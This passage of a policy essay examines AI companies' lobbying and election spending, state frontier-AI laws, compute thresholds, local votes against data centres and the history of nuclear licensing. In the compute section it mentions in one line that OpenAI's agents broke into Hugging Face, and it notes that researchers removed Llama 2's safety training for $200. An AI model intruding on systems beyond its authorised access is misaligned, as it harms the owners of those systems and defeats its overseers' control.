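Lobbying is still a tiny expense for the companies. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Its capital expenditure forecast for the year averages about $35 billion a quarter, or roughly $6,000 for every dollar of federal lobbying. The official figures leave out state lobbying, advertising and grants to think tanks, but even ten times the reported sum would be less than 0.2% of Meta's quarterly capital expenditure.

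Election spending is larger than lobbying spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, including money for groups that do not disclose their donors. Some of that money was unspent after the elections, and some went to state races, which the $79 million excludes.

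A company could spend this much on politics without being able to afford a training run. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spent $170 million on the same elections, about twice as much as the AI groups. This is evidence against the claim that high capital costs give AI companies their political spending power. But high costs may strengthen their motive to spend, because a developer with compute commitments as large as Anthropic's has more to lose from a rule that delays its products than a company with few fixed costs.

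### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the election money came from two networks, each with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single federal standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network says it supports regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and help China.

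Public First began months later as a counterweight and wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit in the network on the condition that none of it be used for elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for policy education can free other donations for campaigning.

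Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Public First's spending shows this is an exaggeration. But both networks depend on people who have made, or hope to make, fortunes from AI, so the industry pays for both sides of the argument over its regulation. Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) takes a harsher view of companies that ask for rules, calling big business "the father of the regulations". Observers who track the money disagree about what Public First stands for. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* labels the group's super PACs "pro-safety", while the tracker from White's newsletter, Citation Needed, lists them as supporting candidates friendly to the AI industry.

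Voters often can't tell that an advertisement comes from either camp. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the groups used bland names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, and ran advertisements that never mentioned AI. Dahl's criterion of enlightened understanding is harder to meet when people don't know which policy a campaign is meant to advance. Other companies also fund political committees. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta was funding super PACs in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google were both backing another.

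### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 in New York's 12th congressional district. The district, in the middle of Manhattan, is so heavily Democratic that the primary was likely to decide who took the seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law.

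Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, attacked Bores soon after he entered the race. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, quotes an early advertisement saying that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Bores warned that the spending would deter other politicians from regulating AI. Groups with Anthropic money then supported him, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi recount in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026), and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. By early June, OpenAI employees had given Bores $57,500, according to Transformer, while their company's president was helping to pay for the campaign against him.

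Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Neither network had backed Lasher, but former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. In his victory speech, Lasher told Anthropic and OpenAI that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, therefore lost to a candidate with much the same views on AI.

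Published totals for the race range from under $10 million to $27 million:

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million | $9.7 million |
| Sledge | not separated | not separated | $21.3 million |
| Stan | $8.1 million | about $15 million | about $23 million |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million |

Transformer's count is low because it dates from almost three weeks before the vote. Sledge and Stan count only the two networks, while Rogelberg counts everything that AI groups spent for Bores. Two other groups, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, had spent about $2.5 million for him by early June. Their later spending probably explains most of the remaining gap. Sledge's total implies that Public First spent about $13 million, slightly less than Stan's figure.

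It is unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Lasher was the favourite anyway, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But $19 million of support could explain much of that rise. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that a legislator who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input can expect expensive opposition.

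### The general election of November 2026

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42% of it on Bores, but became more cautious afterwards. By late October, Sledge found, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the industry had underestimated how much voters disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

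The most the industry spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, which two of Leading the Future's super PACs used to help Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan cites a tally showing that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

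These defeats are weak evidence that voters rejected AI money. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Republicans lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had supported them. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other.

Wins can also be a misleading measure of influence. Most candidates whom the two networks supported had won their primaries, but many were sitting members of Congress, who rarely lose them. White shows that cryptocurrency donors inflated their record in this way. Candidates backed by their main network, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that small sums for sure winners reward loyalty to the industry. Spending on safe seats may therefore gain a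 super PAC goodwill among legislators that its win rate does not measure, even if the spending does not change who wins.

### Research on what money buys

*Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) asks why companies give so little if they can buy policies worth billions. It reviews about forty studies of whether campaign contributions changed votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against what donors wanted. The paper concludes that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as people give to charity.

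Their explanation fits a supporter who sends a candidate $50 better than an investor who gives a super PAC $25 million. They also wrote before the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which opened the way to unlimited outside spending. A super PAC can threaten to fund a politician's opponent, and if the threat is believable, the group has to spend money only when the politician defies it. It can therefore have a good deal of influence while spending little.

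Gilens and Page reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then compared the influence of people on middle incomes, people richer than 90% of Americans, and organised interest groups. The views of people on middle incomes had almost no effect once the study accounted for those of the affluent and interest groups. Both the affluent and interest groups had substantial influence, and business groups had more than mass-membership groups.

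Critics replied that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Bashir (2015) found in simulations that the original study's method tends to underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that the affluent got their way on 53% of the 185 questions on which majorities of the two groups disagreed, and the middle class on 47%. Press reports of the original study often used the word "oligarchy", which suggests a far larger gap. The affluent in this research are mostly well-paid professionals, whose views on AI may have little in common with Marc Andreessen's. The finding about organised business is more directly relevant to AI companies.

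*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, followed 98 issues for four years. The researchers chose the issues at random, giving more weight to those with more lobbying, and interviewed people on every side. The side with more money did not reliably win. Rich groups often faced other rich groups, as they did in the Bores primary, and on most issues policy did not change at all. Lobbyists who defended existing policy therefore had a large advantage over those who wanted something new. But the researchers warned that existing policy reflects earlier victories by the wealthy, and that few lobbyists work on the problems of the poor.

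This suggests that AI companies should do well at blocking laws and badly at getting them passed. In Washington they want to do both. Congress still has not passed a general AI safety law, which suits companies that dislike regulation, but it also has not stopped states from passing their own.

### State laws and the attempt to override them

AI companies had mixed results opposing state laws on frontier AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. According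 to Rogelberg, Newsom also feared it would stifle innovation.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, California's transparency act, which Wiener had also written and Anthropic had endorsed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it to be more like California's act. The table compares the four texts on two points.

| Text | Forbids releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Highest fine |
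|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Yes | 30% of the cost of the training compute |
| SB 53, signed | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Yes | $30 million |
| RAISE Act, after the rewriting | No | $3 million |

The highest fine under SB 1047 for a training run that cost $940 million would have been about $280 million, enough to matter even to a frontier developer. A $1 million fine is less than Anthropic has spent on federal lobbying in one quarter.

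The industry has had less success when it needed new legislation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Companies and investors who disliked state regulation lobbied for this moratorium, though Amodei publicly opposed it. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Late that year House leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Leading the Future, which had raised more than $140 million with its affiliates, was still campaigning in November 2026 for a federal law to override state AI laws.

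President Trump has been more accommodating. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Campaign Legal Center links such help to the millions that AI companies gave to Trump's inauguration. The timing is consistent with that link, but Trump also had his own reasons, including competition with China. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act survived this one. Axios reports that the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia later attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate, and he won his primary.

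### Bills that are weakened or never proposed

Critics of the industry can reply that companies can win even when a bill passes, by getting it weakened first, and the two state laws support this view. Legislatures in two large states voted to forbid the release of dangerously risky models, but neither state ended up with such a rule. Both governors favoured weaker texts, closer to what the companies could accept. This is more persuasive evidence of influence than anything in the election results, because elected majorities did not get a substantive rule they had voted for.

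It is harder to say how much this lobbying achieved. SB 1047 also had opponents with no stake in the large developers, including California Democrats in Congress and academics who worried about its effect on open-weight models. Newsom may have feared losing investment, which would reflect the companies' structural power rather than their lobbying. Hochul had a legitimate reason to copy California, because companies can comply more easily with two similar laws than with two different ones. Both states also passed laws despite objections from investors who wanted none.

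Influence that keeps bills from being proposed is harder still to detect, but researchers have found ways to look for it. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. The company had hardly campaigned against controls, but officials in Gary had anticipated what it would want. A similar study of AI would require finding legislators who shared Bores's views but kept quiet after seeing what happened to him.

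So far, American legislators do not seem afraid to propose AI bills. POGO cites a count of at least 99 in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms from the technology. However, introducing a bill carries little risk for a politician, and a committee can drop it without a recorded vote. Few voters watch committees, so Culpepper would expect business lobbying to be most effective there.

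## How large physical investments give the public leverage

Some researchers argue that the high cost of frontier AI makes democratic oversight easier. Because of that cost, governments have only a handful of developers to watch, and those developers depend on huge buildings and on chips from very few factories. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, whereas AI companies can get a bill weakened without many voters noticing.

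Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make this case at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled staff, but data and algorithms are easy to copy, and a free society cannot require its researchers to hold licences. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Five of the nineteen authors, including the first, worked at OpenAI, a company that such controls would affect. Most of the others worked at universities and research institutes.

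### Four properties of compute

Governments can detect compute because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which was large when the paper came out, draws more than 25 megawatts. Today's one-gigawatt sites draw up to forty times as much. Such a site needs permits, cooling equipment and a grid connection, and satellites can usually spot it. A government can therefore find out who is able to train a frontier model, but it can't tell from outside what the chips are doing. Knowing where OpenAI's data centres were, for example, would not have warned anyone that its agents were about to break into Hugging Face. To learn what the chips are doing, a government has to make their owner report it.

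Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. A government can block chip sales to a particular buyer or order a cloud provider to cut off a customer. The United States already uses export controls to keep advanced chips from China. Smuggling and foreign cloud services weaken these controls, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite them.

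Compute can be measured in standard units, unlike the skill of a research team. Officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Legislators can then define in numbers which developers a law covers, and inspectors can work out whether a site is large enough for a given training run.

Fourth, few companies supply the chips. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A rule that binds one of these companies affects nearly every frontier developer. However, this gives leverage mainly to the governments of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and none to voters in countries such as Brazil or Kenya.

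Sastry and colleagues describe how governments could use these properties, by requiring cloud providers to report very large training runs, keeping an international register of AI chips, or giving computing time to projects that benefit the public. More speculatively, chips could be designed to stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence, or to block a large training run until several parties had approved it. Nobody has shown that either design would withstand tampering.

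The paper also explains why a government might regulate training instead of only punishing harmful uses. A model needs far less hardware to run than to train, and theft or open release can spread copies to people regulators will never find. Training is the last stage at which the model is in one place. Controls on training could also leave ordinary computing alone, because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

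High cost makes AI easier to regulate in these respects, but it only gives a government the means to act, and the obstacles in Washington have mostly been political. Having few developers also helps the companies, because they can agree on a common position quickly, as they did with the White House accord.

### Compute thresholds

The best-known legal use of these properties is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model's developer. The table shows the main thresholds in dollars, calculated with the training-cost formula at $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation.

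| Rule | Threshold | Approximate cost of such a run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | $19 million | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | $190 million | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Same order, models trained on biological sequences | 10^23 FLOP | $190,000 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $190 million | In force |

Under the EU's law, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected the threshold to matter more than the law's wording suggests, because an office with a small staff needs a simple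 way to decide which models to examine.

The American order required developers to report on models above its thresholds. It also covered any data centre with a capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. California later adopted the higher of the order's model thresholds, and applies most of SB 53's duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

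As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models can be trained below any fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years, or in one year if the rate is tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, falls below even the European threshold. It also estimates, more speculatively, that GPT-5 falls below the American one.

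Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models of any period will still need the most compute, so a regulator can keep identifying them by the compute they use. To single them out, it would have to raise the threshold as spending grows, and the rule would then stop covering models as dangerous as those that first prompted it. If the regulator lowered the threshold instead, it would keep those models covered but would also regulate many more developers, most of them harmless. Specialised models are a further difficulty because they can need far less compute. AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed, which is why the American order set a separate threshold for biology.

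Thresholds also miss most of what developers spend on research compute, because the experiments a company runs to learn how to build better models do not count towards any one model's total. Changes after training can matter too. For example, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with a single chip and $200.

Caputo adds that reasoning models improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, and no limit on training compute captures this. When he wrote, many people expected pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, to stop producing gains. It has continued to produce them, but his objection doesn't depend on that prediction. Regulators can still use a threshold to decide which companies to look at first. For deciding which models are dangerous, the Commission's power to judge a model by its abilities is likely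 to remain useful for longer than the threshold.

### The local votes of 3 November 2026

Voters can also use their towns' planning rules, which are a blunter tool. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia, reports that voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026. They approved 27 measures against data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Giella's count of 46 out of 47 evidently includes six votes held earlier in the year.

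| Measure | Number | Where | Labelled non-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | | | |
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | No |
| Partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | No |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | No |
| Zoning rules where there were none | 2 | Ohio | No |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | No |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | No |
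| Statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Yes |
| **Defeated** | | | |
| Statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Yes |
| Rezoning of land for industry | 4 | Ohio | No |
| Permission to build in a particular area | 1 | Nevada | No |
| Terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | No |

Nine of the 40 results were therefore advisory, including all seven in Illinois. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of certain developments, including data centres. That vote spared developers the review but did not approve any particular project.

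Some of the binding measures let residents vote on individual projects. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a vote if a data centre on a former industrial site would cost over $450 million. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $450 million would pay for about 12 megawatts, so any large AI data centre there would need a public vote.

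These towns are not a fair sample of the country. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, including four in Wilmington. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which means many of the votes took place where opponents had already organised. Mahoney's finding that 77% of voters rejected data centre development therefore applies only to those places. But opposition does seem to extend beyond them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a university poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

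Industry money did not prevent these results. Ruddock reports that Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, spent heavily in Ohio, but data centres lost all 21 contests there. Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, backed charter changes in ten Ohio cities and villages, and all ten passed.

### Blocked projects and state moratoriums

Local opposition was holding up projects well before November. *Q1 2026*, from the company 10a Labs' tracker Data Center Watch, counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed from January to March. The tracker's count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

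Another firm, Relae, counts only projects that stopped. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, and valued them at $64 billion. Local governments formally refused seven and ended four more through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, $64 billion would pay for about 1.7 gigawatts, slightly less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The industry's actual loss may be much smaller, because a developer may never have had the money for a project it announced, or may build the same data centre in the next county. In October, large cloud companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar sites despite state restrictions, as Bousquin (2026) reports in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums*.

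States have been slower to act than towns. Legislators in fourteen states proposed data center moratoriums in 2026. Maine's legislature approved one, but the governor vetoed it, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

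Governor Hochul then signed an executive order on 14 July pausing state environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts up to a year while officials write common standards (Axios, 2026, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*). The law firm Linklaters notes that data centres seeking nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid. In early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul, and campaigners were urging her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

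Limiting electricity also roughly limits compute. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, 50 megawatts can run at most about 40,000 H100 chips, so New York's order blocks new clusters much smaller than those the revoked federal order covered. New York's order applies equally to data centres used for other purposes, such as streaming films.

Voters can also influence data centres through the officials who set electricity prices. In Georgia, voters elect the commission that regulates utilities. Ruddock reports that Democrats won control of it for the first time since 1996, after the effect of data centres on household bills had become an election issue.

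### What a local veto can affect

Delays are so expensive that a refusal costs a developer money even if it builds elsewhere. A town that can delay a project therefore has bargaining power. New York's plans, for instance, include requiring developers to contribute to grid upgrades.

But a local veto affects only one decision about a model, which is how much compute the developer can obtain. It doesn't give residents a say in what data the developer uses, which dangers it tests for or when it releases the model, and none of the measures that Ballotpedia lists concerned these decisions. People in Granville, Ohio, voted to keep out data centres, but their employers and schools can still use models trained in Texas.

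Widespread refusals of new data centres could strengthen the leading developers, because a shortage of sites hurts newcomers more than companies that already have data centres and long contracts. Opponents who dislike the power of a few large companies might therefore end up protecting those companies from competition.

The vetoes have probably had more influence on AI policy by changing what politicians talk about. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that after Hochul's order, the industry's supporters feared that Democrats elsewhere would follow her. By late November, some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives were urging a national moratorium. Companies could not escape that by moving to another state, but it would regulate buildings rather than models. To turn anger about a construction site into rules for testing models, legislators would have to write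 a separate law, which the companies' lobbyists would be ready to oppose.

### Whether voters were rejecting AI

AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) interprets the votes as a sign of bipartisan anger over the AI boom. The measures themselves are weak evidence for this, because Ballotpedia's descriptions of them mention size, power, water, land and money, but not AI. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water and electricity demand, noise, the amount of land and pressure on local utilities. A canvasser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors.

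Residents' reasons for objecting determine how companies can respond. If residents object mainly to noise and higher bills, a developer can pay for its own power supply, install quieter cooling and perhaps win the next vote. The measures in Grove City, Janesville and Perry, the Ohio village that asked for financial guarantees, would still allow such a deal. If residents object to AI itself, no improvement to the building will satisfy them. A full ban is consistent with either motive. Pollsters could help distinguish the two motives by asking people whether they would accept a data centre that raised nobody's bills and used little water.

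Some opponents have a third demand, which is to be consulted. Mahoney traces the movement partly to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site and the lack of public oversight. He says they want a meaningful say in whether polluting facilities get built in their communities at all. That demand is democratic, even though it concerns the site and not the models running there.

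### Governments' leverage and public participation

By Dahl's criteria, the local votes were more democratic than most decisions about AI. Every ballot counted equally, and citizens, rather than a council or company, put some of the questions on the agenda by collecting signatures. The main shortcoming was inclusion, because a data centre can raise electricity bills across a region, but only people in the town or county could vote on it.

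Controls on chips and training runs would involve the public far less. Officials would read reports from cloud providers and decide which developers could buy chips, and much of their information would be secret. Sastry and colleagues count standards bodies and decision-makers at AI companies, as well as lawmakers, among the possible "policymakers". A dictatorship could use the same controls without consulting anyone. The physical scale of AI therefore gives leverage to whoever governs the territory or the supply chain. The public shares that leverage only where voters can choose, question and remove the officials who hold it.

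Sastry and colleagues also warn that controlling compute could concentrate power. A government able to switch off chips remotely could use that ability against its critics, and hackers might gain control of the shutdown system. Companies would have a strong reason to capture an agency that decides who may train a model.

Requiring several parties to approve a large training run would stop a single company from taking a dangerous step alone, but it would also give each party great power over the technology. Any of them could block useful projects as well as reckless ones. Each would also need to know enough about the run to judge it, so more people would have access to trade secrets.

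The paper proposes safeguards under which governments would leave consumer devices and small-scale computing alone, protect privacy, and impose controls in advance only where punishing harm afterwards would not be enough. Governments should also periodically review which chips they control and follow proper legal procedures. These limits are sensible, but they rely on courts and legislatures that are willing to enforce them against a security agency.

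A regulator that finds five developers easier to supervise than fifty may also come to prefer a concentrated industry. It might then treat cheaper training and open-weight models mainly as threats to its control, and the five developers would have an incentive to encourage that view.

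## Nuclear power: state ownership, hearings and referendums

Nuclear power is a good test of whether high cost by itself shuts the public out. A reactor takes years and billions of dollars to build, and few organisations can attempt one. Yet the public's influence ranged from almost nothing to the ability to keep a finished plant from opening, so cost alone does not seem to prevent democratic control.

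### What a reactor costs and who pays

The table gives approximate costs for four American plants. The first three are in 2025 dollars, but Vogtle's total is not adjusted for inflation.

| Plant | Capacity | Began operating | Cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yankee Rowe, Massachusetts | 175 megawatts | 1960 | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland (two reactors) | 1,718 megawatts | 1975–77 | $3.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
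| Seabrook, New Hampshire | 1,150 megawatts | 1990 | $15 billion | $13 billion |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | 2,200 megawatts | 2023–24 | $35 billion | $16 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, more than twice the cost of building a gigawatt of generating capacity at Vogtle. The upfront investment required in the two industries is at least comparable.

American utilities raise that money from shareholders and lenders, then recover it from customers through rates that regulators approve. Manufacturers have sometimes taken losses. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million (about $700 million today), expecting to lose money. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) puts the losses that General Electric and its rival Westinghouse made on such contracts in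 the hundreds of millions of dollars. In France, Italy and Austria, companies owned wholly or mostly by the public built the reactors, so citizens bore the cost as taxpayers or customers.

### From state monopoly to private reactors

The United States began with complete state control of nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed no private commercial use and put the whole programme under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The law emphasised weapons and secrecy. Citizens could elect the members of Congress who oversaw the AEC, but had no practical way to learn about a particular decision or object to it.

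A 1954 act let companies own reactors. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, and one commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race". The act required the AEC to promote the industry and to protect the public from it. People with an interest in a proposed reactor could now ask for a hearing on its licence.

An early case showed how little the AEC wanted their help. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it would be safe there. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commission refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and in August it granted a conditional permit by three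 votes to one. A labour union challenged the permit in court, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the AEC's power to let construction begin before it had settled every safety question.

Congress was able to respond to the Detroit case sooner because the industry needed government insurance. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor. A General Electric manager told Congress that without government insurance the company would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. This threat was more explicit than the silent pressure Lindblom and Block described. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and added $500 million of government cover, bringing the total to $560 million, or about $6.4 billion in today's money. If an accident caused more damage than that, victims would receive further compensation only if Congress approved it.

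Senator Clinton Anderson attached conditions to the bill that required the AEC to publish its experts' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked both conditions but accepted them to avoid endangering the insurance. The public therefore gained regular hearings through the same law that limited its right to compensation. In 1962 Congress made hearings optional at the second licensing stage, when a finished plant needs permission to start operating.

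### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

Outsiders won their most important legal victory in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay, though they did not stop the plant. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss the environment at a hearing only if a participant raised it. Environmentalists sued while the plant was under construction.

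In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court held that the AEC had to weigh environmental harm itself at every stage, rather than sit "like an umpire" while others argued. Environmental Law Reporter (1971) observed that the ruling was also an implicit warning to all other federal agencies. The AEC did not appeal, and had to review plants that were already running or half built.

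The Calvert Cliffs plant still produces electricity, but the people who sued changed how the government licensed every later reactor. They succeeded only because Congress had passed a law the court could enforce. In a 1978 case about the Vermont Yankee plant, the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally may not impose procedures on an agency beyond those the law requires.

By then the AEC no longer existed. Its two duties had damaged its credibility, and critics compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. The damage was most obvious in its handling of emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated leak without reaching the reactor core. The tests differed in many ways from a real reactor, but the AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

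The industry, for its part, complained that licensing took too long. After the oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. In October 1974 President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency took over research and promotion. Both began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The new regulator had no duty to promote reactors, but the public's part in licensing stayed much the same.

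### How outsiders took part in licensing

People who formally joined a licensing case were known as intervenors. Some were environmental groups with lawyers, some were state governments, and many were individuals who lived near the site. In the 1970s a case for a construction permit ran as follows:

1. The utility applied, and government staff and the outside expert panel reviewed the plant's safety. Staff also reviewed its environmental effects.
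2. The commission announced a hearing, and anyone who wanted to intervene filed a petition listing the issues they wished to raise.
3. A licensing board decided which issues to admit. Intervenors could argue that a plant broke a regulation, but generally could not attack the regulation itself.
4. The board heard evidence from the utility, the staff and the intervenors, and made a decision.
5. The losing side could appeal within the commission and then to a federal court.

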